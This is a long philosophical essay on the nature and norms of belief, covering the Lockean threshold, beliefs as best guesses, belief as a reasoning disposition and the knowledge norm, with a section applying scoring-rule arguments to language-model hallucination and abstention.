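In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst (2017) compares belief to a grade and credence to a score. A student who scores 98 on an exam may get an A, which is the best possible grade but not the best possible score. Her grade is still not a separate achievement from her score.

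In the same way, you could give Nadia's state two marks, one as a belief and one as a credence. As a belief, it gets the lowest mark, because believing the ticket would lose was worse than believing it would win or believing neither. As a credence, 0.999 in a falsehood is also terrible, but 1 would have been slightly worse. The comparison with grades also makes the two ticket holders less puzzling, because someone with 89 can miss an A that someone with 90 gets. But schools have reasons for giving grades and for putting the cut-offs where they do, and a Lockean needs a reason for putting the line between belief and mere confidence at one place rather than another.

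### A threshold from the value of being right

Dorst finds one in epistemic utility theory, which tries to derive rules of rationality from the aim of being accurate. Suppose a true belief earns *R* points, a false one costs *W* points, and having no belief either way scores 0. Nobody knows in advance which beliefs are true, so the best anyone can do is to maximise her expected score. If her credence in *p* is *c*, believing *p* has an expected score of

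*cR* − (1 − *c*)*W*.

This is above 0, and so better than having no belief, exactly when

*c* > *W*/(*R* + *W*).

The right-hand side is the Lockean threshold. For example, if a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 49, the threshold is 49/50, or 0.98. Someone with a credence of 0.99 expects 0.99 − 0.01 × 49 = 0.5 points from believing, so she should believe. With a credence of 0.97 she expects 0.97 − 0.03 × 49 = −0.5 points, so she shouldn't. Nadia, with a credence of 0.999, expects 0.95 points. When her ticket wins, her belief is false and she loses 49 points, but this is bad luck, since believing was still the best choice given what she knew.

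Dorst argues that the penalty for a false belief (*W*) must be larger than the reward for a true one (*R*), which puts the threshold above one half. If the reward were larger, you could believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. One of these beliefs would be true, so you would be certain of a net gain, which is absurd.

The scoring also explains why a Lockean isn't troubled by the lottery. If Nadia believes of every ticket that it will lose, she has 999 true beliefs and one false one whichever ticket wins. With the numbers above, she scores 999 − 49 = 950. Someone who has no beliefs about individual tickets scores 0. Nadia knows that one of her beliefs is false, but she knows she'll score higher than someone who avoids the contradiction.

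Some readers will conclude from this that the scoring should also penalize inconsistency in its own right. Dorst rejects a separate ban on inconsistency. He thinks that if accuracy is supposed to explain what is rational, nobody should add rules that don't come from accuracy. He also shows that there is still a threshold for each proposition when the value of a belief depends on which other beliefs you have. That proof assumes that the order in which you consider questions doesn't affect what it is rational to believe, just as renumbering exam questions shouldn't change which answers are sensible.

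The derivation assumes that there is something wrong with a false belief and doesn't show it. Dorst starts from the claim that a true belief is better than none and a false one is worse. Papineau, who sees nothing wrong with a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn, could accept all the algebra and ask why that belief should carry a penalty. Without a penalty, *W* is 0 and so is the threshold, and people may believe whatever has any chance of being true. The derivation converts a truth norm into advice for people who are uncertain, but it doesn't give them a reason to accept the norm or determine the size of the penalty. The threshold was 0.98 only because the example used a penalty of 49.

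It also supports only the normative form of the thesis. To argue for the descriptive form, Dorst tells a story about a philosopher, Billy, who claims to have discovered a new mental attitude called "thredence". People have a thredence in *p* when their credence in *p* is at least 0.3 but below 0.4. Billy hasn't discovered anything, because people's credences already explain whatever thredences are supposed to explain. Dorst thinks the same is true of belief. If you can tell what a rational person believes from her credences and her priorities, there is no need to posit belief as a further state.

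That step depends on the claim that beliefs have no role of their own. Many philosophers think they do have one, because people can't keep every remote possibility in mind and have to take some things for granted. Dorst agrees that something has to play this role, but he thinks being sure plays it rather than believing. Nadia wasn't sure she would lose. She kept her ticket until the draw, which would have been pointless if she had ruled out winning.

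### Beliefs as best guesses

A single threshold doesn't fit the way people talk. If you are about to toss a coin three times, you'd probably say you think it will land heads at least once, although the probability is only 0.875. But Dorst imagines a study that finds a 0.9 chance that a new fundamental particle exists, and he wouldn't say he thinks it exists until there was more data. In a three-horse race where the favourite has a 0.45 chance, people happily say they think the favourite will win.

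Dorst concludes that the threshold varies with the question people are trying to answer. His main example is also a lottery, in which Steve has bought 480 of the 1,000 tickets and 520 other people have one each. The natural answer to "Who do you think will win?" is "Steve", but the natural answer to "Do you think Steve will win or lose?" is that he'll lose, even though the probabilities are the same.

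The scoring rule can explain this. Suppose at first a true belief about who will win earns 1 point and a false one loses 2, so the threshold is 2/3 and nobody has a belief about Steve. The question "Who do you think will win?" invites people to name someone without worrying too much about being wrong, so the penalty for naming the wrong person falls. Once the penalty is 0.92, the threshold is 0.92/1.92, or about 0.479, and Steve's 0.48 chance of winning is enough for people to believe he will win. When the question is whether he will win or lose, the two answers have equal priority, so people choose the more likely one, that he will lose.

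If Steve had only 5 tickets and 995 other people had one each, he would still be the likeliest winner. But the penalty would have to drop to about 1/199 of the reward before anyone believed he would win. When asked who will win a lottery like that, people say they have no idea, unless the questioner makes clear that she just wants their best guess.

Dorst holds that beliefs are best guesses of this kind, though people often contrast guessing with believing. This view gives him another answer to Fantl and McGrath. When someone asks Nadia whether her ticket will win or lose, her best guess is that it will lose. By guessing, she takes a stand of a sort, because she picks one answer over another. If the ticket wins, she guessed wrong, even though she never claimed to be sure.

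Dorst argues that the threshold for belief can move with the question, but only within limits. If a question makes it easier to believe that Steve will win, it must also make it harder to believe that he'll lose, so nobody can rationally believe both at once. This is Dorst's reply to the objection that a moving threshold makes the thesis empty, since you could explain any set of beliefs by choosing suitable thresholds.

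In *Belief is weak* (2016), Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre also argue that to believe something you only have to think it likely, while to assert it you need to be close to certain. This fits Nadia's case quite well. Before the draw she could say "I think it will lose", but if she flatly told a friend "It will lose", he might ask how she knew.

Holguín holds in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* that someone who thinks Steve will win is guessing that "Steve" answers the question under discussion, and that this guess can be rational however low her credence in it. He also denies that people's credences determine what they think. So although Holguín and Dorst both connect belief with guessing, Holguín's view isn't a version of the Lockean thesis.

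The two approaches also treat contradictions differently. As Littlejohn explains, a best guess is the most likely complete answer to one question, so conflicting guesses belong to different conversations. If the question is which ticket will win, Nadia can't guess that each ticket will lose, because that doesn't answer the question. A Lockean with a fixed threshold says she believes all 1,000 propositions at once, one for each ticket, that it will lose.

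Much of the case for weak belief rests on how people use the words "think" and "believe". "Nadia doesn't think her ticket will win" normally means that she thinks it won't, but "Nadia isn't certain that her ticket will win" doesn't mean that she is certain it won't. Some philosophers take the first pattern as a sign that a word stands for a weak attitude. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that ordinary English has several other ways to say what people believe, and that these fail the tests for weakness. If he is right, the way people use "think" and "believe" can't show that the ordinary concept of belief is weak.

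Weak belief is also hard to reconcile with the truth norm. Under the "may" version, you may believe only what is true. If beliefs are best guesses, someone who picks Steve as the most likely winner breaks this rule whenever Steve loses, which will happen more often than not. She guessed wrong in those cases, but it is hard to agree that she did something she wasn't allowed to do when she was asked for her best guess and gave it.

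### What disappointment and blame require

Littlejohn thinks that Lockeans and defenders of weak belief both overlook a stronger kind of belief, which shows up in people's feelings. Someone who wants to win can hope to win or be pleased that she has won. She wants the same thing in both cases, but she is pleased only if she believes she has won. Similarly, someone who fears bad news isn't yet upset by it because she doesn't yet believe it.

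The night before the draw, Nadia is 99.9 per cent confident that she'll lose, but she isn't disappointed. She will be disappointed if she later reads in the newspaper that somebody else's ticket has won. Reading this hardly changes her confidence, which was already above any threshold a Lockean is likely to suggest. So her disappointment doesn't seem to come from a high credence.

The reason isn't just that the draw was still in the future. Littlejohn points out that people can be pleased in advance about something they regard as settled. And if a tennis tournament took place last week and you know only the odds, you may say you think the favourite won without being pleased or displeased about it.

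Two of his cases distinguish this kind of belief from confidence more clearly. In one, your Aunt Agnes writes that she saw your Uncle Vic help attack a prison guard. In the other, you know only that Vic was one of 1,000 prisoners in the yard and that 999 of them attacked the guard. The probability that Vic took part is then 0.999, the same as the probability that Nadia's ticket would lose. Aunt Agnes is sometimes wrong, so her letter might leave you less confident than that. Yet most philosophers who discuss such cases think it can be reasonable to blame Vic because of the letter, but not because of the numbers alone.

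If that is right, no threshold of confidence below certainty will pick out the kind of belief that blame requires, because a large enough prison yard would make you more confident than the letter does. Littlejohn leaves open the possibility that Lockeans have correctly described some other state.

Nadia's best defence is therefore to admit that her guess was wrong but deny that she ever regarded the matter as settled. She couldn't have said that if she had read a misprint in the newspaper and thrown her ticket away in disappointment.

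### Paying a chatbot to say "I don't know"

The same calculation appears in proposals for testing language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary tests encourage models to guess. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so its expected score is higher than if it admitted ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

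Their proposal is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and score the answers accordingly:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 |
| Wrong answer | −*t*/(1 − *t*) |
| "I don't know" | 0 |

If the model's answer has a probability *c* of being correct, its expected score is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering beats abstaining when its expected score is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. So the model should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above the target.

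This is Dorst's formula with *R* = 1 and *W* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a target of 0.9 requires 9, and a target of 0.98 requires 49, as in Nadia's case. For a target of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 2/3. Even with a target of 0.5, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365 − 364/365, or about −0.99, so "I don't know" is the better response.

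The rule applies to answers, though, and answering isn't the same as believing. Suppose a model's answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct. The model should give it if the target is 0.75 and abstain if the target is 0.9. If giving the answer amounted to believing it, changing the target in the instructions could create or remove the belief. Dorst might accept that, since he lets the threshold depend on the context. For anyone who thinks belief is more stable than that, the rule only covers when the model should answer.

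The derivation also doesn't show that a model has credences. Kalai and colleagues refer to the test-taker's beliefs, but in their mathematics these are a probability distribution over the possible ways of marking the answers. They assume this distribution to work out the best response, and don't claim to have found one inside a model.

A very simple program could do well under this rule. If it looked up capital cities in a list that is 99 per cent accurate and replied "I don't know" to every question about birthdays, it would answer and abstain at the right times for a target of 0.9. But nobody would say it has a credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

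A more demanding test is to ask the same questions with different targets and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and in 2025 they left open whether existing models had it. A model that passed would have to be sensitive in some way to how reliable its answers are, but a program with a table of its past success rates on each topic might also pass. To show that a model has a degree of belief in a proposition, researchers would need evidence that the same degree also explains its other choices.

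Scoring answers also requires a standard of correctness. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. In that sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia, whether or not they are true. Kalai and colleagues are now interested in plausible falsehoods, but a scoring rule can only reward agreement with the answer key. If the key lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Canberra" loses points, and a model trained on enough tests like this would learn to answer "Sydney".

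## A sandwich and an allergy: belief as a disposition in reasoning

Hannah makes three sandwiches and puts them in the fridge. She tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right, and then she leaves. Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, comes for lunch and asks for almond butter, so Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right.

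Suppose the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon instead, and peanut butter would kill him. He slightly prefers almond butter to tuna. Sarah can see which sandwich is tuna, but the other two look alike, so she gives him the tuna.

Ross and Schroeder designed the two cases so that Sarah has the same evidence about the sandwich on the right in both, namely what Hannah told her. Presumably she should also be equally confident in both cases that it contains almond butter. The cases differ in how bad a mistake would be.

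Philosophers disagree about what Sarah believes when Algernon is the guest. Some think she no longer believes that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, because believing takes more confidence when more is at stake. Ross and Schroeder think she still believes it but has stopped relying on it.

### Why people take things for granted

Their account starts with Renzo, who has 20 minutes to return a DVD to a shop on Canal Street. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it won't stop at Canal Street, in which case he'll have to pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train will therefore cost him either $2 or $7, an average of $4.50, so he takes the express.

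Renzo takes a lot for granted here. The Broadway fare might have gone up, or someone might mug him on the train. If he is reasonable, he isn't certain that the fare is the same or that he won't be mugged, but he couldn't consider every such possibility before the shop closed.

He can't decide each time what to ignore, either, because deciding whether to ignore muggers would take reasoning, and he would have to ignore things in that reasoning too. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic tendencies to treat some uncertain propositions as true. But people must sometimes override these tendencies, or Sarah would hand Algernon the sandwich on the right. So Ross and Schroeder propose that believing something at least involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, which the believer can override when she notices how bad a mistake would be.

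In *Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment*, Schroeder (2017) writes that when he gets a party invitation addressed to "Mark", he doesn't consider how embarrassing it would be if his name weren't Mark and the hosts turned him away. He would refuse to bet his life against a penny that his name is Mark, but he thinks he can refuse and still believe that it is.

### The same choice from different reasoning

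Suppose Renzo is more cautious and allows for a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket, in which case he'll have to buy another. He now has four possibilities to consider:

| Possibility | Probability | Cost of Broadway train | Cost of express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket works, Broadway train stops | 0.49995 | $2 | $3 |
| Ticket works, Broadway train doesn't stop | 0.49995 | $7 | $3 |
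| Ticket rejected, Broadway train stops | 0.00005 | $4 | $6 |
| Ticket rejected, Broadway train doesn't stop | 0.00005 | $9 | $6 |

If he multiplies each cost by its probability and adds the results, he gets an expected cost of $4.5002 for the Broadway train and $3.0003 for the express, so he takes the express again.

Renzo makes the same choice with either calculation, but he reasons differently. In the simple calculation, he treats it as true that his ticket will work, because he compares the trains just as he would on the condition that it works. In the longer one, he treats it as highly probable. Someone watching him on the platform couldn't tell which calculation he had done.

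If believing something just means being confident enough for the stakes, the cautious Renzo believes that his ticket will work, since he is confident enough to act as if it will. But he might allow for a rejected ticket every time he takes the train. He would then not be disposed to treat it as true that his ticket will work, so on Ross and Schroeder's account he wouldn't believe it.

They use another character, Quirin, to extend the point to every view on which belief is a high enough credence, including the Lockean thesis. Quirin tends to treat something as true when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but only as extremely probable when his credence is above 0.999999 and below 1. Suppose he believes something with a credence of 0.995. If belief is just a high enough credence, he would still believe it if his credence rose to 0.9999999. But he would no longer be disposed to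 treat it as true, so on these views that disposition can't be essential to belief.

A defender of credences could accept this but deny that the disposition is essential to belief. She could say that Quirin also believes the more probable propositions and just reasons with them strangely. So Quirin's case will persuade only those who already think that beliefs are what people reason from.

In a more ordinary example from Weatherson, someone remembers that the Florida Marlins won the World Series in 2003, and is exactly as confident that a certain lottery ticket will lose. She would use the baseball result to work out how many times National League teams won in that decade, but she wouldn't take it for granted that the ticket will lose. Weatherson thinks she believes only the baseball result.

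### Why false beliefs are wrong

Suppose Hannah mixed up the sandwiches, and the one on the right is peanut butter. Ross and Schroeder would explain Sarah's mistake like this:

1. Sarah believes that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, so she tends to treat this as true when she reasons.
2. When she does, she is using a picture of the fridge in which the almond butter is on the right.
3. The actual fridge has peanut butter on the right, so her picture doesn't match it.
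4. So Sarah tends to reason in a way that gets the sandwich wrong, and in that sense she is wrong about it.

If Hannah had remembered the order correctly, the picture would have matched and Sarah would have been right.

If Sarah had instead reasoned with a high credence, say 0.99, she would have given little weight to the possibility of peanut butter on the right, but she wouldn't have left it out. This fits Fantl and McGrath's claim that someone who is merely confident takes no stand.

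Weatherson used to hold a stakes-sensitive view and now agrees with Ross and Schroeder that it couldn't explain why false beliefs are incorrect. He now argues that the mistake is in an inference. For example, suppose Sully can choose one of two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year, and bet B pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully remembers that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he reasons that B can't do worse than A and might do better.

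If Sully had misremembered and another team had won in 2004, A could pay out when B didn't. His reasoning would show only that B is better if the Red Sox won in 2004, but he concluded simply that B is better. That would be a mistake in reasoning even if neither bet paid anything.

### Do beliefs come and go with the stakes?

Fantl and McGrath preferred the stakes-sensitive view to a fixed threshold. On this view, a believer is confident enough to act as if the proposition were true. Ross and Schroeder also attribute the view to Dorit Ganson and to Weatherson's earlier work.

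Suppose giving Algernon almond butter instead of tuna gains 1 point and killing him loses a million. Then Sarah should give him the sandwich on the right only if her credence that it is almond butter is above 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.999999. With Almira, who would be only a little disappointed by the wrong sandwich, 0.9 might be enough. So if Sarah's credence is 0.99, she believes that the sandwich is almond butter when Almira asks for it, but not when Algernon does.

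This seems odd if Hannah mixed up the sandwiches. It would mean that Sarah was wrong about the sandwich when Almira came but not when Algernon came, because she didn't believe the falsehood then, even though she was just as confident of it. Yet if Sarah found out about the mix-up after Algernon had eaten his tuna, she would probably say "I thought that one was almond butter!" and be relieved that she hadn't relied on that. Her reaction isn't decisive, since people also use "thought" for guesses, but it fits Ross and Schroeder's account better.

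In another of Schroeder's examples, a woman on a Ferris wheel is 98 per cent confident that her seatbelt would hold if she leaned out. If it broke at the bottom she would fall four feet, but at the top she would fall to her death. On the stakes-sensitive view, she believes at the bottom that the belt would hold, stops believing it at the top and believes it again when she comes down. She repeats this for five circuits, although she learns nothing new about the belt. At the bottom she can predict that she'll soon give up a belief she takes to be true.

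The view also has trouble with propositions that make no difference to what people do. Ross and Schroeder give the example that Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. Nothing most people do depends on this, so they act as if it were true however low their credence, and they count as believing it. Weatherson's earlier version avoided this by also requiring a credence above 0.5. But on that version, someone who knows that a die has a 2/3 chance of landing on 1, 2, 3 or 4 believes that it will, as long as the result doesn't affect what they do. Weatherson now calls this absurd, and holds that a believer must be willing, at least sometimes, to take the proposition for granted.

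Weatherson still thinks that high stakes can make people lose a belief. Suppose Stella is very sure that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, and someone offers her a bet on it in which she wins a penny if she is right and dies if she is wrong. Ross and Schroeder say that she can refuse and still believe that steel is stronger. Weatherson objects that she could then conclude that she would win a penny and lose nothing by taking the bet. She would like a penny, so her refusal would be incoherent.

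Ross and Schroeder could reply that Stella overrides this conclusion along with the belief about steel, and reasons from her credences instead. This makes her refusal rational, but it also means that a rational person sometimes acts against her beliefs. That is a problem for their view, though perhaps a smaller one than saying that a ridiculous bet can make her stop believing that steel is stronger than Styrofoam.

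On their account, the stakes can still affect which beliefs it is rational to form. Schroeder's example is the belief that you don't have a penicillin allergy. If it is false, relying on it could cause a severe reaction any time you need an antibiotic, while taking a different antibiotic has little downside. So it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence than you would need for most beliefs. Because the risk will be there at every future hospital visit, it isn't a reason to keep dropping and re-forming the belief.

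### A standard or just a description?

Sarah's picture of the fridge doesn't match the fridge, but this isn't obviously a criticism of her. A map that still shows a demolished bridge doesn't match the world either, and the map isn't at fault. The explanation shows at most that Sarah's belief is incorrect as a belief, which doesn't imply that she ought not to have it. Papineau could accept all of this and still see nothing wrong with having a false belief about his lawn.

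Stainton's *Robust Belief States and the Right/Wrong Dichotomy* (1999) discusses an argument, supposedly inspired by Wittgenstein, that beliefs aren't states in one familiar sense of the word. According to this argument, believing something necessarily makes a person right or wrong, but being in a state of that kind doesn't. This isn't very convincing if "wrong" just means that the person's picture of the world doesn't match the world, since a state that represents the world as being a certain way has to match it or fail to. The argument is stronger if "wrong" means that the person has violated a standard with authority over her, because a disposition to reason from a false premise isn't obviously a violation of anything.

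Ross and Schroeder treat belief as a mental shortcut with two competing aims, to reach good conclusions and to save effort. They suggest that one way to assess beliefs is to count them as rational only to the extent that they come from procedures that balance these aims well. This gives people a reason to avoid false beliefs in general, because false premises tend to lead to bad decisions.

But the reason is about procedures, and it doesn't extend to every false belief. Trusting Hannah might be the best procedure even on the day she mixes up the sandwiches. A false premise can also be harmless. If the Broadway fare had gone up to $2.50, Renzo would have been wrong about the fare, but the express would still have been the better choice. So anyone who thinks people should never have false beliefs needs a further argument.

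### Why a supposition isn't a mistake

Imagine a friend asks Renzo what the Broadway train would cost him if it didn't stop at Canal Street. Renzo supposes that it won't stop and answers "$7". He is then treating it as true, in Ross and Schroeder's sense, that the train won't stop. But if the train does stop, Renzo wasn't wrong about anything. So treating a falsehood as true isn't enough to make someone wrong.

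Weatherson distinguishes between asking how many full centuries have passed since the Battle of Agincourt and asking the same thing on the assumption that the battle was in 1415. Someone who believes that it was in 1415 answers "six" to both. If you ask him how many it would be if the battle had been in 1315, he'll correctly say "seven". He would be wrong only if he left out the assumption and told you that the battle was seven centuries ago.

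He still believes in 1415 while he does this sum. In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal draws on the philosopher Soter, who thinks people can deliberately stop a belief from having its usual effects on their reasoning. Fogal gives lying and hypothetical reasoning as common examples. When the man finishes the sum, he relies on 1415 again without having to decide to.

People sometimes act on an assumption without treating it as an "if". A defence lawyer might plan a whole trial on the assumption that her client is innocent. If he is guilty, she wasn't necessarily wrong about him, because she may never have believed he was innocent. She relies on the assumption when she chooses witnesses, but not when her sister asks over dinner whether he did it.

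A belief isn't limited to one task like this. Schroeder adds that believing something closes the question by default. If the lawyer believed her client was innocent and wondered whether to look into it, her default answer would be "No, since he's innocent". If she only assumes it for the trial, she may go on wondering. This suggests that Sarah is wrong because the picture she uses by default is false. Renzo and the lawyer each used a picture for a particular purpose, and they aren't wrong if that picture turns out to be false.

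### Believing without being able to reason

In *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, Wimmer (2021) argues that someone could have beliefs without being disposed to reason at all. He imagines Numan, who is like an ordinary human except that one part of her brain does all her reasoning, while other parts handle memory, perception and speech. Surgeons then remove the part that does the reasoning.

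Numan can still remember what she learned before the operation. She'll say it if someone asks, and she'll be surprised if it turns out to be false. She can even act on it, as long as the action doesn't require reasoning. Wimmer finds it hard to deny that she still believes it. But he argues that since she can't reason, she has no disposition to treat it as true in reasoning.

This also affects the explanation of error. If Numan believed before the operation that Sydney was the capital of Australia, she seems just as wrong afterwards, even though she no longer tends to reason as if it were.

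Wimmer considers several versions of the reply that Numan would treat it as true if she reasoned. One version requires only that she either doesn't reason or treats it as true when she does. This is trivial, because anything that never reasons meets the requirement, even a stone. Tuman, a patient just like Numan except that she has no opinion on the matter, also meets it. Tuman isn't right or wrong about Australia's capital, so a disposition she shares with Numan can't explain why Numan is wrong.

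Another version of the reply is about what she would do if she regained the ability to reason. In Wimmer's example against it, you are in a dreamless sleep and falsely believe that Liège is in France. A tiny wizard inside you removes or corrects your false beliefs whenever you are about to reason. You have the belief while you sleep, but you would never reason from it. Wimmer claims only that defenders of the reply have to say which circumstances count, not that the example defeats every version of it.

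They could instead question whether Numan has lost all ability to reason. To be surprised by a map that marks Canberra as the capital, she has to notice that it conflicts with what she believes, which looks like a small piece of reasoning. Or they could limit their claim to normal believers, since Wimmer admits that most of his cases are too unusual to count against such a claim. Numan's state could then be a belief because states of that kind normally supply people with premises. The explanation of her error would depend on what such states normally do, not on what Numan herself tends to do.

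Defenders could also drop the reference to reasoning and say that a believer tends to treat the proposition as true in some way, for instance by consciously judging that it is. Wimmer would regard this as conceding defeat, but most of the explanation of error would still hold, because someone who judges that Sydney is the capital has a false picture of Australia even if she infers nothing from it.

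### What a system would need

Ross and Schroeder think that a reasoner without human limits wouldn't need outright beliefs. It could weigh every possibility by its probability and never take anything for granted. If it had no beliefs, its credences could be far from the truth, but it wouldn't be wrong in the way Sarah was. So being extremely good with probabilities wouldn't be enough for a machine to have beliefs.

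To make an error like Sarah's, a system would need a state whose content is a definite proposition. It would have to use that proposition as a premise in a range of tasks, without allowing for the possibility that it is false. It would also have to do this by default, not just because someone had asked it to suppose that the proposition is true.

An AI system might not need to be able to override the disposition to have beliefs. Weatherson describes a stubborn man who uses his city street directory even for hiking, although he knows he has excellent reasons not to. Weatherson says the man is irrational but still has beliefs.

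None of this requires a human brain, but it does require reasoning, and it isn't clear what counts as reasoning. A satnav whose map still includes a demolished bridge will plan routes across it. It compares routes as it would on the assumption that the bridge was there, which is close to what Ross and Schroeder mean by treating something as true. Anyone who denies that a satnav has beliefs must explain what else reasoning involves, or why the satnav's data lack the right kind of content.

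A guidebook that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia doesn't reason, so on this account it has no beliefs. A chatbot that plans a trip to Sydney to visit the national parliament might believe that Sydney is the capital, but the plan alone wouldn't show it. The chatbot might have given some weight to Canberra and still settled on Sydney, as the cautious Renzo settled on the express, or the user might have asked it to pretend that Sydney was the capital. The evidence would be better if the chatbot also relied on the falsehood in tasks where nobody had mentioned it. Researchers can test for this by training a model to accept a false claim.

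## A stopped clock and an out-of-date chatbot: the knowledge norm

Petra looks up at a station clock that shows ten past three and believes that's the time. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If she had looked five minutes later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong. Bertrand Russell used a similar example in 1948, and most philosophers agree with him that someone like Petra doesn't know the time.

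Petra's belief satisfies the truth norm but breaks the knowledge norm, which is that you ought not to believe something unless you know it. Timothy Williamson, Jonathan Sutton and Alexander Bird all defend this norm. In *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, Engel (2005) agrees that people ought to believe only what is true, but holds that the norm for belief is better understood as knowledge.

The knowledge norm gives a simple explanation of why false beliefs are incorrect. Nobody can know something false. A student who says she knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia only thinks she knows it. So anyone who has a false belief has broken the norm.

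But Petra has broken the knowledge norm too. If "incorrect" means breaking that norm, her belief about the time is incorrect, even though a passer-by with a working watch wouldn't correct it. A defender of the norm could say instead that her belief is correct but she still shouldn't hold it. In that case, truth makes a belief correct, and the knowledge norm is an extra demand on believers that doesn't explain correctness.

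### From truth to knowledge

Williamson argues that if you shouldn't believe falsehoods, you also shouldn't believe anything without adequate evidence that it's true. He compares this to burial. If you must not bury people who are alive, you also shouldn't bury anyone without evidence that he is dead. Doing so is negligent even if he turns out to be dead.

Lottery cases are supposed to show how much evidence a belief needs. Nadia was almost certain that her ticket would lose, yet many philosophers think she shouldn't have believed it outright, because the odds alone didn't put her in a position to know. Williamson holds that evidence is adequate only if it puts the believer in a position to know.

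Littlejohn, in *Moore's Paradox and Epistemic Norms*, accepts the point about burial but thinks it leads only to a norm of truth and a norm of evidence. He argues that you could get from those two norms to a knowledge norm only by assuming that it's irresponsible to do something unless you know it's permissible. Together with the knowledge norm, that assumption would mean you may believe something only if you know that you know it. But a nervous student can know the date of a battle without knowing that she knows it, and nobody thinks she should give up her belief. The assumption would also make Petra irresponsible for trusting a station clock.

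Littlejohn explains the lottery differently. Suppose a friend emails you the night before a draw to say that his ticket will lose, so he might as well sell it for a penny. This is bad reasoning even if the ticket does lose. Another friend emails to say that he can't afford to go on safari, so he'll repair his house instead of buying an elephant gun. He doesn't know that you have bought him a ticket that would pay for the safari if it won. His ticket loses too.

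Neither friend knew that his premise was true, because each premise depended on the draw. Both beliefs therefore violate the knowledge norm for the same reason. Littlejohn sees nothing wrong with the second friend's reasoning. He concludes that the first friend went wrong because he had only the odds to go on, which he could have noticed himself.

Littlejohn also considers what an observer would say about a belief. Suppose you drive through a region full of convincing fake barns and happen to look at a real one. Most philosophers deny that you know it's a barn. But an observer who knows all this wouldn't call you mistaken or tell you to stop believing it, as she would if your belief were false. Steven Reynolds had pointed out that locals who hear you are driving through the region wouldn't say you should believe you saw a barn. Littlejohn replies that these locals don't know which building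 you saw, and that once they learn it was a real barn, they have no reason to object.

Petra's case is less clear, since an observer would probably tell her not to rely on that clock. But this advice corrects her false belief that the clock is working, and doesn't show that she is wrong about the time.

Another argument for the knowledge norm comes from how strange it would be for Petra to say, "It's ten past three, but I don't know that it is." Michael Huemer thinks this sounds absurd because consciously believing something commits you, on reflection, to endorsing the belief fully, and calling it knowledge is the fullest endorsement there is. Littlejohn points out that there are two different requirements here:

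- You ought not both to believe *p* and to believe that you don't know *p*.
- If you don't know *p*, you ought not to believe *p*.

The absurd sentence supports the first requirement, but the knowledge norm is the second. Petra meets the first, because she thinks she knows the time. An argument from what people can sensibly say about their own beliefs doesn't easily apply to someone who is unaware that anything is wrong.

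Some defenders appeal to function instead. They argue that inquiry has lasted because it produces knowledge, much as hearts have lasted because they pump blood, and that this function sets the standard for beliefs. Inquiry also produces true beliefs, so they have to add that producing knowledge is its main function, on the grounds that knowledge is worth more and people can usually get it. Papineau's objection applies here too. Even if Petra's belief isn't what inquiry is for, it doesn't follow that she has done anything she ought not to have.

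### Being in a position to know

The knowledge norm may still have an advantage over the truth norm. Bykvist and Hattiangadi criticised the truth norm for requiring people to believe things they can't believe or can't go on being obliged to believe. In *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, Swindlehurst tries to word the knowledge norm to avoid these problems.

He first considers the rule that you ought to believe *p* if and only if you know *p*. Anyone who knows *p* already believes it, so nobody could ever break the part of the rule that tells people what to believe. And like the narrow version of the truth norm, the rule doesn't forbid any belief. Swindlehurst therefore defends a different rule, which Hattiangadi had considered and rejected:

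When you consider whether *p*, you ought to believe *p* if you are in a position to know it, and ought not to believe it if you aren't.

On this account, you are in a position to know *p* when you would know it if you believed it. This solves the problem of Ana's blindspot, the proposition that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining. If she believed this, it would be false, so she wouldn't know it. She is therefore never in a position to know it, so she ought not to believe it, and her obligation no longer changes with whether it is true at the time.

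The rule also doesn't require anyone to believe truths that are too complicated to grasp, since nobody is in a position to know them. It fills a gap in Whiting's "may" version of the truth norm, which allowed Leo to have no opinion about his job even after the owner had handed him a signed contract. If Leo now believed that he was the head chef, he would know it, so he ought to believe it if he considers the question.

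Hattiangadi objects that someone could be in a position to know *p*, believe it and still fail to know it. To work out what someone would know if she believed *p*, philosophers usually look at the possible situations where she believes it that are most like the actual one. Hattiangadi thinks a believer might end up in a situation that isn't among these, where she follows the rule but doesn't know *p*. Swindlehurst replies that forming a belief doesn't move anyone to a different possible situation. If someone believes *p* and doesn't know it, then it isn't true that she would know *p* if she believed it, so she wasn't in a position to know it.

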